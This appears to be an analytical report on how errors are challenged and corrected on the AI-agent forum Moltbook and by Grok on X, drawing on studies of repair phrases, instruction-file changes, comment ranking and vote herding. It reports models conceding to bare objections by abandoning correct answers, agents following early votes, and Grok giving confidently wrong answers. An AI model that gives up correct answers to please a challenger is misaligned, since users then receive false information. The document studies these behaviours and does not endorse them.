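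Experiments using questions with known answers show how often language models correct their errors when challenged. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers on a general-knowledge test and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Since 66% of its first answers were right, it corrected 14.7% of all its answers and abandoned 9%, a net gain of 5.7 points.

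Such challenges raise accuracy only if enough of the challenged answers are wrong. If *a* is the share of challenged answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. At the rates above, challenges raise accuracy if fewer than 76% of the answers are right, and lower it by about 8 points if 90% are right. On a forum, indiscriminate challenges to a mostly reliable agent could therefore introduce more errors than they fix, even if the agent replied to every one.

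Reply length also mattered. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and the gain disappeared. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its full replies with a concession such as "You're right", often without changing a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' search would count those words as a repair.

A challenge that supplies the right answer works far better than a bare objection. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, examined 81 wrong short answers that the model Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked once more. Further requests to answer again corrected two, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Across the models Tran tested, telling a model it was wrong unsettled correct answers but rarely fixed incorrect ones.

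Lee's models did much better than Tran's after a bare objection, probably because they had four options to choose from and space to work through them. Tran's models had to recall a fact and state it briefly, and the 81 errors had already persisted after a second request. A factual dispute on a forum looks more like Tran's test. A challenger there who posts only "source?" gives the author little help in correcting the error.

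Agents also adopt one another's answers when nobody offers an argument. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates among five GPT-4o agents, first asked each agent to reconsider alone, to separate this effect from ordinary second thoughts. Of the answers that agents kept after reconsidering, 29.3% changed to another agent's answer once the agent saw the others' answers without their reasons. When one of the others was right, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones.

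Evidence can also mislead an agent into abandoning a correct answer. Tran gave models a retrieved sentence about each question they had already answered. When the sentence lacked the correct answer, the models fixed at most 16% of their persistent errors and changed up to 70% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

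## Which platform settings make an agent return and repair?

Authors on Moltbook return after only about 1.2% of challenges, but those that do often address the objection. A platform could try to raise that rate by showing agents the text of a challenge, notifying them of it, or adding "answer your replies" to the instructions they execute. Zhang and colleagues tested the first two in a controlled experiment. Moltbook's operators tried the third on the live forum in March 2026, while Zerhoudi and colleagues were still collecting data.

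### Seeing the challenge

The experiment used five short exchanges, one for each pair of communities in the comparison with Reddit. In each, a person had written a claim and a challenge to it, and a language model replied as the claim's author. The models replied in ten personas, which differed in traits such as deference and confidence.

Zhang and colleagues showed the model the challenge in half of the runs and told it only that a reply existed in the other half. Half of the runs also included a notification that another user had replied to the post. A third setting, a sentence telling the model to expect some back-and-forth, made little difference. The researchers ran all eight combinations at three levels of randomness and collected 12,000 replies from each of four models. They then searched the replies for the same repair phrases they had looked for on the forums.

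| Model | Repair phrases, challenge visible | Repair phrases, challenge hidden | Effect of notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40–42% | 8% | +4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64–69% | 28–34% | +25 to +34 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43–54% | 10–12% | −3 to −7 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 49–55% | 37–48% | +14 to +20 points |

The ranges cover the three levels of randomness. Seeing the challenge raised the rate in all four models, and it mattered more than the notification in all of them except gpt-oss-20B.

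A visible challenge also gives the model more text to read, which might affect its reply regardless of the text's content. To check, Zhang and colleagues collected another 1,800 replies from GPT-5.4, replacing the challenge with a neutral comment of the same length on the same subject. Repair phrases appeared in 7.3% of these replies, compared with 7.8% with no comment and 40.9% with the challenge. Length therefore doesn't explain the effect. The model might still be echoing the language of disagreement, which the neutral comment lacked.

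All of these results come from replies to the same five challenges. With thousands of replies, the estimate is precise for those five, but we can't tell from them how much the effect would vary with other challenges.

### Words of concession

The search also counts polite phrases such as "sorry" and "thanks for", so a reply like "Sorry, I can't see your comment, could you repeat it?" would count as a repair. This matters most when the challenge is hidden, because a model can't correct an error that nobody has pointed out to it. Even then, gpt-oss-20B used repair phrases in more than a third of its replies. Seeing the challenge may have raised its rate of repair phrases only slightly because it apologises a lot in any case.

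The notification may have produced similar empty concessions in GPT-5.4. The model's rate of repair phrases was about 38% when the challenge was visible, the notification was on and the sentence about back-and-forth was included. That was slightly below its average for all runs with a visible challenge. The rate was only 2% to 3% with none of the three. This suggests that the notification added repair phrases mainly when the model couldn't see the challenge.

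Zhang and colleagues again did not score who was right, so even a concession to a visible challenge may not be a correction. A model that conceded to every objection would score 100%. The 33-point gain for GPT-5.4 shows that the model responds to the content of a challenge, but it does not show that the model corrects a third more of its errors.

### The experiment begins where Moltbook's agents stop

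Every run in the experiment ended with a reply because the researchers asked for one, whereas on Moltbook the agent that wrote the post usually doesn't reply. This makes the two sets of rates hard to compare directly. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless compare GPT-5.4's lowest rate, 2% to 3%, with Moltbook's rate of zero direct repairs. They suggest that the remaining gap comes from things they did not vary, such as the feed or the agents' memory.

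Much of that gap may come from counting challenges that received no reply. If authors return after 1.2% of challenges and use a repair phrase 41% of the time when they do, about 0.5% of challenges should be followed by a repair phrase from the author. The observed share with a repair phrase from anyone was 0.35%. The agents on Moltbook run on various models, so the match could be a coincidence, but the low return rate is enough to explain the figures without assuming that agents who do return are also reluctant to concede.

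The experiment also understates what a notification could do on a real forum. The models that received a notification without the text of the challenge could not open the thread, whereas a deployed agent could open it, read the challenge and reply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that notifying an agent is not enough, which is right if the agent never sees the challenge. But they did not test whether a notification gets an agent to open the thread, the step missing on Moltbook.

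### Six changes to the instruction files

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the live forum through its instruction files. They collected 41 copies of the heartbeat checklist, the skill file and a later file of rules, all saved by the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, between 30 January and 5 March 2026. By comparing successive copies, they identified six changes. They measured activity for a week before and a week after each change, except the last, which had only four days of later data.

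| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between comments | None visible |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Limits on posts, comments and new communities in an agent's first 24 hours | Actions on the first day fell 88% |
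| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83% |
| 25 February | Arithmetic puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose 160%; the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist, with replies as the first priority | Posts fell 48%; author participation barely changed |

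(The change on 5 February probably explains why Li and the Passau group gave different lengths for the heartbeat.)

This before-and-after design uses the earlier week to estimate what would have happened without the change, so it works only if nothing else important happened at the same time. Moltbook introduced the puzzle and loosened its rules on following on the same day, 25 February, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A group of agents that kept the old instructions would have helped, but the researchers didn't have one.

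Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that limits on what agents could do worked immediately, while advice had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. The advice in the files was to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers, and the researchers saw no sign that agents did so. But they did not count corrections, and their classifier probably missed many disagreements.

The evidence that the limits worked is also weaker than the percentages suggest. After 8 February, new agents could post three times and comment 20 times in their first 24 hours. They averaged 3.57 posts, which is above the limit, but only about 0.4 other actions, and a limit of 20 comments can't by itself bring the average that low. Ayan found that tens of thousands of agents made their first post on 9 February, and that 96% of that day's posts were token commands and similar transactions. Many of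 the new agents had probably come to claim tokens and had no reason to comment.

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Such posts in the general community fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but mostly because total posting collapsed after the previous week's surge. Their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and their number would have fallen by about 80% even if the share had stayed the same. The share had fallen to 15.1% by the week before 25 February, so the ban may have had a slower effect, but it rose to 53.1% the following week.

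The distinction between limits and advice is also not always clear. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48% fall in posts in March to a new line in the checklist, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." They class it with the hard constraints, although it is only text that an agent can ignore. If the line did halve posting, the position of an instruction matters more than whether the server enforces it. But posting had more than doubled the week before, so the surge may have been ending anyway.

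### When replies became the first priority

The March change most directly concerns whether agents return to their own posts. Until then, the checklist had no step for checking those posts for replies. The new version replaced eight steps with four, built around a single "home" request that returns recent activity concerning the agent. It also made replying to activity on the agent's own posts the top priority.

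Authors commented in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the new priority needed more time to take effect. But an agent with a heartbeat every 30 minutes would have run the checklist 192 times in four days. If most authors had been running the new version and it worked as intended, some increase should have been visible.

The comparison could have missed an increase, though. The researchers date the redesign to about 1 March but divide the data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine saved the new file. If the earlier date is right, the new version was already live for about four of the seven days in the "before" week. Authors also had less time to return to threads posted in the last few days of the data. The result doesn't support the idea that the checklist brought authors back, but it is too weak to show that it failed.

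The same redesign also made upvoting an explicit step, but this worked little better. The share of comments receiving an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts receiving one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

Later data doesn't show whether authors began to return. The weekly reciprocity that Ayan measured until 29 March stayed near 2.7%, but that measure doesn't count authors who answer critics under their own posts. The nesting rate in the same data is a 61-day average, and half of all the comments date from the first nine days, so even a large change in March would have had little effect on it.

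*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive that runs until 14 April, in which 14.6% of the comments were by agents on their own posts. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12.7%, which is a share of threads, and an agent can comment on its own post without answering anyone. The 14.6% also combines the weeks before and after the redesign, and the archive holds comments for only 23.8% of the posts that had received any.

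Gautam and colleagues report that 5.85% of links were reciprocal, but their counts of 1,774 mutual pairs and 127,238 links give 2.8%, close to Ayan's figure. They also found that daily posts had settled between about 12,000 and 35,000 after the February surge. The volumes before and after the March redesign both fall within that range, which is another reason not to attribute the whole drop to the new checklist.

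Thread depths vary more in the data that De Marzo and colleagues collected until October than they did at launch, as one would expect if more agents were answering replies. The data does not show when the change happened or whether agents were answering replies to their own posts.

### How an agent finds its own thread again

An agent that starts a new session at each heartbeat has only its saved files to remind it of a false claim it posted, while a person may remember the claim and look for reactions later. Suppose the agent posts at 10:00 and another agent challenges the post at 10:02. At 10:30, the first agent starts again with its instructions and whatever Moltbook sends it. If it receives only the newest posts, it has no reason to look for the challenge.

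The agent is also unlikely to come across the thread by chance. Gautam and colleagues recorded a median of 20,421 posts a day in March and April, or about 425 every half hour. At that rate, a list of the 25 newest posts covers less than two minutes of activity. By the next heartbeat, the agent's post would be hundreds of places down the feed.

According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the skill file tells the agent to record when it last checked Moltbook, which helps it decide when to check again but not which threads to open. The agent could keep a list of its posts and check each one, but the default routine doesn't save such a list. Unless the owner adds one or something similar, the platform has to return the thread to the agent, and the agent's instructions have to make it read what it receives.

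Some agents retain more of their history. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Their software normally continued the same session from one check to the next and summarised older material when the session became too long. An agent set up this way may still have its earlier post in context when someone challenges it, although a summary could easily omit a single claim from a comment. Owners can configure memory differently, which helps explain why accounts of agents' memory conflict.

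Wilson and colleagues also wrote their own checklist, whose first step was to check notifications and reply to any comments on the agent's posts. The agents ran it about every 20 minutes, and two of them had their files wiped at each session. This setup could have shown whether a notification is enough to make an agent return to a post it doesn't remember. But the researchers measured the length, style and location of what the agents wrote, not whether the agents answered challenges or repaired their claims.

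Their custom checklist shows that an owner can replace Moltbook's heartbeat file entirely, so a change to that file may not reach every agent. The installation commands that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in a January 2026 blog post also saved a copy of the file on the owner's computer, and an agent that ran this copy would miss later changes. Other agents probably don't follow the heartbeat at all. Among the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, Zerhoudi and colleagues found median gaps between actions of less than four minutes, far shorter than the heartbeat interval.

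Many agents had also stopped altogether. Of those with at least five recorded actions, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when the Passau data ended. Notifications can't get an agent to correct its errors if its owner has switched it off.

### Instruction, interface and model

Zerhoudi and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for why agents don't return to what they posted. They blame the model in one place, because the behavior persisted through all six changes, and the instructions in another, because the checklist had no step for reading replies. The second explanation fits the evidence better. Five of the six changes did not tell agents to return, so their failure to bring agents back is not evidence about the model. The sixth did, but the data after it covers too short a period and is too muddled to tell whether agents ignored it.

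The interface determines what an agent can respond to once it returns. The experiment is good evidence for this because it kept the model and the exchange the same and changed only what it showed the model. A home request that returned the text of each challenge would save the agent a step compared with one that returned only a count of new replies.

How often an agent repairs its errors depends partly on its model. Under the same conditions, Qwen used repair phrases much more often than GPT-5.4, and the notification raised Qwen's rate considerably while slightly reducing Llama's. But an owner's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Wilson and colleagues counted phrases associated with disagreement, including "but" and "however", relative to the number of sentences. The rate ranged from 10.8% to 20.2% across five models with the same default personality, and from 3.2% to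 32.7% across five personalities on the same model. These figures are only suggestive because each condition had one agent, and they measure how often agents object, not how they respond to objections.

An agent can also return, read the challenge and write a good correction that nobody sees. Wilson and colleagues' agents had to solve a deliberately garbled arithmetic problem within five minutes to make a comment public. If an agent failed or ran out of time, its comment stayed invisible.

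## Do votes and ranking lift corrections or bury them?

A correction that everyone can see still competes with the other comments in the thread. Votes often decide which comments appear first, but Moltbook's agents seldom vote on comments, and when they do, they almost never downvote.

### How forums order posts and comments

The simplest way to order comments is by time. Sorting by oldest first always leaves an error above its correction, while sorting by newest first puts the correction on top until later comments push it down.

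Suppose an early comment gives a wrong answer and gets 100 upvotes and 20 downvotes. Someone posts a correction three hours after the comment, and it gets 10 upvotes and no downvotes. By net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), the error leads 80 to 10, and the correction would need 81 upvotes and no downvotes to pass it. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, objects that ranking by net votes favors comments with more votes. Sorting by the share of upvotes gives too little weight to the number of votes, since a comment with two upvotes and no downvotes outranks one with 100 upvotes and one downvote.

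A "hot" score trades votes against age. On Reddit, an item with more upvotes than downvotes scores

H = log₁₀(s) + t / 45,000

where *s* is its net votes and *t* is when it appeared, in seconds after a fixed date. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 100 net votes adds no more than going from 1 to 10. The 45,000 seconds are 12.5 hours, so an item needs ten times the net votes to keep level with one that is 12.5 hours newer, as mitodl's *Sorting* explains. In the example, the error's lead in votes is worth log₁₀(80) − log₁₀(10) = 0.90, or about 11.3 hours. A correction that appears three hours later stays below the error, but one that appears 12 hours later would outrank it with the same 10 votes. Forums mostly use hot scores for posts, so this helps a correction only if it is a post of its own.

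For comments, Reddit offers a "best" order that allows for small numbers of votes. It treats the votes so far as a sample and ranks each comment by the lowest share of upvotes that is reasonably consistent with that sample. This is the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval:

L = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of upvotes, *n* is the number of votes, and *z* sets the level of confidence (1.96 for 95%). The error has *p* = 0.833 and *n* = 120, which gives a score of 0.76. When all votes are upvotes, the formula reduces to n/(n + z²), so the correction, with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, scores 10/13.84, or 0.72, and ranks below the error. With 12 upvotes it would just pass the error, and with 20 it would reach 0.84. But if it received a single downvote, perhaps from whoever made the error, it would need 19 upvotes to pass instead of 12.

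The result also depends on *z*. The code in *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016), adapted from Reddit's, sets *z* to 1.28, which corresponds to 80% confidence. At that setting, the correction already wins with 10 votes.

| Sorting rule | Error (100 up, 20 down) | Correction (10 up, 0 down, 3 hours later) | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | Earlier | Later | Error |
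| Newest first | Earlier | Later | Correction |
| Net votes | 80 | 10 | Error |
| Share of upvotes | 83% | 100% | Correction |
| Hot score, counting time from the error | 1.90 | 1.24 | Error |
| Lower bound, 95% confidence | 0.76 | 0.72 | Error |
| Lower bound, 80% confidence | 0.79 | 0.86 | Correction |

### Late comments get fewer votes

The correction has to collect those twelve votes from near the bottom of the page. Because the confidence score ignores time, early comments collect the votes while newer ones stay at the bottom, where nobody sees them, according to *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm*, a design note for Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit. Lemmy instead places new comments near the top at first, so that people can vote on them, and lets the advantage fade after about a day.

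Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004) found a similar problem on the technology site Slashdot, which gave some users a turn as moderators who could raise or lower a comment's score. The moderators were more likely to overlook comments that came late in a conversation or replied to another comment. Much of a conversation could also pass before they identified its best and worst comments. A correction always comes later than the error and is often a reply to another comment, so it tends to have both disadvantages.

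Early votes also influence later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), a randomised experiment with 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site. They gave some new comments an upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. The upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The downvote had no lasting effect, because other users voted the comments back up. An error may therefore keep the advantage of a lucky first upvote, though a correction may recover from an unfair downvote.

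None of this shows how high corrections usually appear. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 million direct replies to 1,841 misleading posts. The researchers used a language model to find replies that disputed the post with reasons or evidence, whether or not the reply was right. These made up 15.1% of the replies, and the first one typically appeared within six minutes. If such replies were spread evenly across posts and X displayed replies in random order, someone who read five would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one. Ranking could raise or lower that figure a great deal, but the researchers did not measure the position in which X displayed the replies.

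*Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) cites a study of COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter in which ordinary users wrote 96% of the corrections, and these drew more attention than corrections from professional fact-checkers. But this only compares two kinds of correction, and the users' corrections could still have had far fewer readers than the errors.

An experiment that showed people the same thread ranked either by popularity or by a bridging algorithm would help settle whether ranking lifts corrections or buries them. *Community Notes* (2025) defines a bridging algorithm as one that favours content that appeals to people on both sides of a disagreement. Researchers do not seem to have run this comparison for corrective comments.

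### How agents respond to votes

Agents can follow early votes even more closely than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment on music downloads, using 168,480 agents and 13 language models. Each agent in turn saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

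Some agents saw nothing about earlier choices, so their recommendations measured each song's own appeal. Others saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles either in random order or sorted by that number. For each model, the researchers ran each arrangement eight times, starting the counts at zero each time.

For all 13 models, when songs were sorted by recommendations, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its own appeal did. For 12 of the models, this was also true when the recommendation numbers were displayed without sorting the list. In 15 of 16 runs of the original experiment with people, popularity moved closer to the songs' own appeal as more people chose. With agents, it sometimes moved closer and sometimes further away, and the average change was close to zero when the list was sorted. An early mistake by a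 crowd of agents may therefore last longer than one by a crowd of people.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them. Choosing a song also has no correct answer, whereas a correction can point to evidence that might persuade agents to ignore the votes. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted. Agents running on the newer models of late 2026 may do better still, although Hashemi and colleagues found that resisting the crowd did not guarantee that a model's early mistakes would later be corrected.

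Agents can also make votes meaningless by approving of everything. *Bias Cascade* (2026) repeated the test of one early vote with 12 simulated readers and a comment about extending library hours during exams. The comment started at −1, 0 or +1, and all 12 readers upvoted it each time, so it finished at 11, 12 or 13. The first vote didn't influence any of the readers, but their votes carried no information either. If agents upvote whatever they read, a comment's score only reflects how many agents have read it, which favours older comments. The test used a single, inoffensive comment, and agents might upvote a plainly false one less readily.

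### What happens when nobody votes

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of 6.7 million comments on Moltbook had no upvotes and only 1,084 had a downvote. If the upvoted comments were scattered at random, about three-quarters of threads with ten comments would have no upvoted comments. Upvoted comments probably cluster in popular threads, which would leave even more threads without any.

When every comment has a score of zero, the tie-break rule determines the order. An error in a comment stays above its correction if the oldest comment comes first, but the correction starts on top if the newest does. The studies of Moltbook do not report which rule the site uses, although this rule may affect more threads than the voting formula does.

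A single upvote lifts a comment above all those that have none, so corrections and errors are equally easy to promote. An owner who runs two agents can have one upvote the other's comments.

The lack of downvotes causes a separate problem in threads where agents do vote. The confidence formula becomes n/(n + z²), where n is the number of upvotes. This score rises with every upvote, so it produces the same order as counting upvotes. In the earlier example, the correction could overtake the error with 12 votes only because 20 readers had voted the error down. If those 20 had not voted, the error would score 0.96 and the correction would need 101 upvotes to pass it.

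Agents rarely downvote posts. De Marzo and colleagues found that 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes on posts up to October 2026 were downvotes, while Zerhoudi and colleagues give 10–20% as typical of Reddit. Of the posts with comments, 86% had an upvote and 1.3% had a downvote.

De Marzo and colleagues found that the share of downvotes was slightly lower in large discussions, although one might expect it to be higher if some of them are large because agents are arguing. Upvotes also grew more slowly than comments, so a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in step. They tested several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and none accounted for the difference. An agent that sees only a post's score can't tell whether the comments beneath it are objections.

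### What the votes reward

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes on Moltbook do not reflect quality, partly because a post's upvotes correlated only weakly with its features. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.063 with word count and 0.018 with the presence of a link. The correlation with the number of comments was higher, at 0.317, possibly because upvoted posts are more visible and so attract more comments.

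These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because length is a poor measure of quality. A long post can be wrong, and a good correction may take one sentence. Nobody has checked whether accurate comments on Moltbook get more votes than inaccurate ones.

Votes on harmful content are a better test. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to find toxic, manipulative and malicious posts and comments. The ten accounts that produced the most had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes between them, a ratio of about 368 to one. The average across all accounts in the analysis works out to about 190 to one. The classifier surely made mistakes, and harmful content isn't the same as false content. Still, if agents rarely downvote scams and abuse, they seem unlikely to downvote factual errors.

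Reputation is no better a guide. Moltbook gives each agent a karma score, which is meant to reflect how other agents have voted on its contributions. Karma is extremely concentrated. The paper gives its Gini coefficient as both 0.935 and 0.966, on a scale where 0 means every agent has the same amount and 1 means one agent has everything. The median agent had 1 point and the average was 29.

The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most about 31,000 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that the leading accounts got their karma from outside the normal voting system, although they do not rule out that comments supplied some of it. Across all agents, karma had almost no correlation (0.050) with how much an agent posted and commented.

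Karma may still affect whose posts get attention. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma points drew a response 95.8% of the time, compared with about 40% for all posts, so a newcomer who publishes a correction as a separate post might get little attention. But automated token commands lower the overall figure, so the disadvantage for a newcomer with a substantive post is probably smaller than this gap.

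Being first may also help. The first comment in a thread drew the largest share of the nested replies 17.5% of the time, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as a sign that agents respond to position rather than content. By chance alone, the first comment would lead 20% of the time in a thread with five top-level comments and about 8% of the time in one with 12. Posts that received comments averaged about 12, so there probably is an advantage, but the paper gives no baseline to measure it against. Part of the advantage may also come from the first comment having the most time to collect replies.

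More voting would not necessarily fix this. Moltbook asked agents in its March checklist to upvote what they "genuinely enjoy", and Wilson and colleagues asked their agents in their own checklist to upvote what they found interesting. An agent could follow either instruction and still upvote an entertaining falsehood.

### What an agent receives when it reads a thread

An agent that reads through a programming interface receives only the items it requests, whereas a person who doubts the top comment can keep scrolling. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* gives an example of a request for a post's comments that ends in "limit=100&sort=new". This request returns up to 100 comments, starting with the newest, so the agent misses a correction in 101st place unless it asks for more.

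For agents, this cut-off may matter more than the exact order. When Hashemi and colleagues' agents saw no recommendation counts, most models chose songs about equally often from every part of the list, while people strongly favoured certain positions. An agent that receives all 100 comments may therefore notice a correction in 80th place that most people would never reach. But the experiment used a list of 48 short titles, and a model may read 100 full comments less evenly.

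*Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of Moltbook's early weeks, found that requests for later comments on busy posts could return the same top comments again. Ayan requested threads in several orders to see more of them and still captured only 78.8% of all comments. De Marzo and colleagues could later page through longer threads, but the largest had 113,707 comments, so reading all of it would take more than 1,100 requests, which an ordinary agent has little reason to make.

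Under these limits, the sort order determines which corrections are available. With newest first, a correction drops out of the first request once 100 more comments have arrived, which can happen quickly when bots flood a post. With a vote-based order, a correction with no votes appears in the first 100 comments only if the tie-break rule places it there. The agent can choose the order, but in practice the choice is usually made by whoever wrote its instructions, or by the platform if the instructions don't specify one.

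Some agents don't request the comments at all. Wilson and colleagues gave their agents a checklist with steps to fetch the 25 newest posts, find three that interested them and comment on those, but no step for reading the existing comments. The request for posts returns each post's score and number of comments, but the comments themselves require a separate request. An agent that followed the checklist literally could reply to a false post without seeing a correction in the thread. Reading the comments first would often not have helped, because there had been little time for anyone to correct such new posts.

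## What happens when an AI assistant is wrong inside someone else's thread?

When a user tags Grok under someone else's post on X, Grok's answer appears as a reply to the user's question, at least two levels below the original post. Other readers have to find the question among the replies to see the answer.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 of these questions and their answers, covering the period from 7 March 2025, when Grok arrived in X threads, to 28 May. Users asked 79.8% of the questions inside an existing thread. They wanted information in about 37% of the questions and asked Grok to verify something in another 18%.

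Unlike Moltbook's agents, Grok nearly always returns to a thread, so a user who doubts an answer can tag it again and usually get another. The median answer took 2.7 minutes in that sample and 59 seconds in early 2026, according to *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026). But X now limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers when demand is high, so other users can't always challenge it.

### Most answers have almost no audience

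Among the answers that Bobek and colleagues collected, the median one had been displayed 44 times on X and had no likes, reposts or replies. The researchers attribute the small audience mainly to the answers' position inside threads. People also tend to ask late, a median of 5.2 hours after the thread began.

Few people therefore see a typical error, which limits both how many it misleads and how many could correct it. Suppose one viewer in 200 knows an answer is wrong and would post an objection. The chance of at least one objection is then about 20% with 44 viewers (1 − 0.995⁴⁴) and over 99% with 1,000. The person who asked is the most likely to see the answer, but may not know enough to spot a mistake.

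Small audiences also add up. Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant on X, between February and September 2025. If one answer in ten were wrong, there would be more than 150,000 errors, nearly all in different places. A correction under one would not reach readers of the others.

The median is a poor guide to the rare answer that spreads widely. Bobek and colleagues also had to leave out exchanges with missing posts, so they may have missed some of the worst errors if those were deleted. Impressions exclude people who see an answer secondhand. In July 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of a starving child in Gaza, and a user asked Grok what year they were from. Grok wrongly answered that they showed Yemen in 2016. Users then flooded the replies to Sanders with the same claim, according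 to a fact-check by the German broadcaster DW (2025). The impressions for Grok's answer would not include someone who read only those replies.

### How often is Grok right?

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, since revised with two more authors as *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren report the results of the September 2026 version, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked about. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

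An earlier version, Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?*, was less favorable to Grok. It found that Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample was only 100 posts. Even with the newer version's 188 posts, each percentage could easily be off by several points. The newer result gives no good reason to think that Grok agreed with professionals less than they agreed with each other.

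Grok and professional fact-checkers can have the same rate of agreement but make very different mistakes. Fact-checkers who disagree may be making fine distinctions about a partly true post, while Grok may sometimes be plainly wrong. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show that Grok was wrong 42% of the time, or that it was as reliable as a fact-checker.

The data in the earlier version do set a rough minimum for the error rate. On 13.6% of the posts that both assistants rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one was wrong each time, so their average error rate across all the posts they both rated was at least 6.8%, half the disagreement rate. The real rate is probably higher, because both assistants can make the same mistake.

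These figures describe Grok-3, a model from 2025, and newer versions may do better. How X sets up the assistant may matter too. In the earlier version of the paper, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often when the researchers queried it through its API than when it answered as a bot on X.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans in the same paper, fact-checks by AI assistants changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party. An assistant this persuasive can probably also convince people of an error, although the summary of the experiment doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

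### What a reader can check

Wack and Warren studied what evidence Grok gave when users asked it to check a claim. They sampled 10% of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with a phrase such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 requests. Their main analysis covered requests about posts that started a thread, for which they recovered 30,390 answers. Only 30.4% of these answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

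A Claude model sorted the answers. Wack and Warren describe a check in which two people reviewed the model's reading of Grok's verdicts on 100 of them. That check did not cover the sources, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large sample suggests.

An answer based on unnamed "reports" is hard to challenge because readers can't check them. Grok also declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered questions about, and gave a mixed verdict on 20%.

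But naming a source doesn't make an answer right. In one of the errors described below, which would have counted among the 30.4%, Grok credited a photograph to a named Reuters photographer who had not taken it. Still, a reader could have checked the credit by searching the photographer's work, as a fact-checker later did without finding the picture.

Good sources can also improve Grok's own answers. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users repeatedly asked it about an AI-generated video of damage at Tel Aviv's airport. DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, found in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) that 31% of Grok's answers said the damage was real before the post had a Community Note. The answers became more accurate after the note appeared and Grok began citing it. Other information about the video was probably spreading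 at the same time, so the note may not fully explain the improvement. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

If Grok reads the note on a post, one correction can improve many later answers, including those to people who never saw the note. The correction does not change answers Grok has already posted.

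### Do Grok's own errors get notes?

X allows notes on replies, but they seem to be extremely rare. Wack and Warren looked at posts that users had asked Grok about and found that X had displayed a note on one of the 5,384 replies. It had displayed notes on 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that had started a thread, a rate almost 180 times as high.

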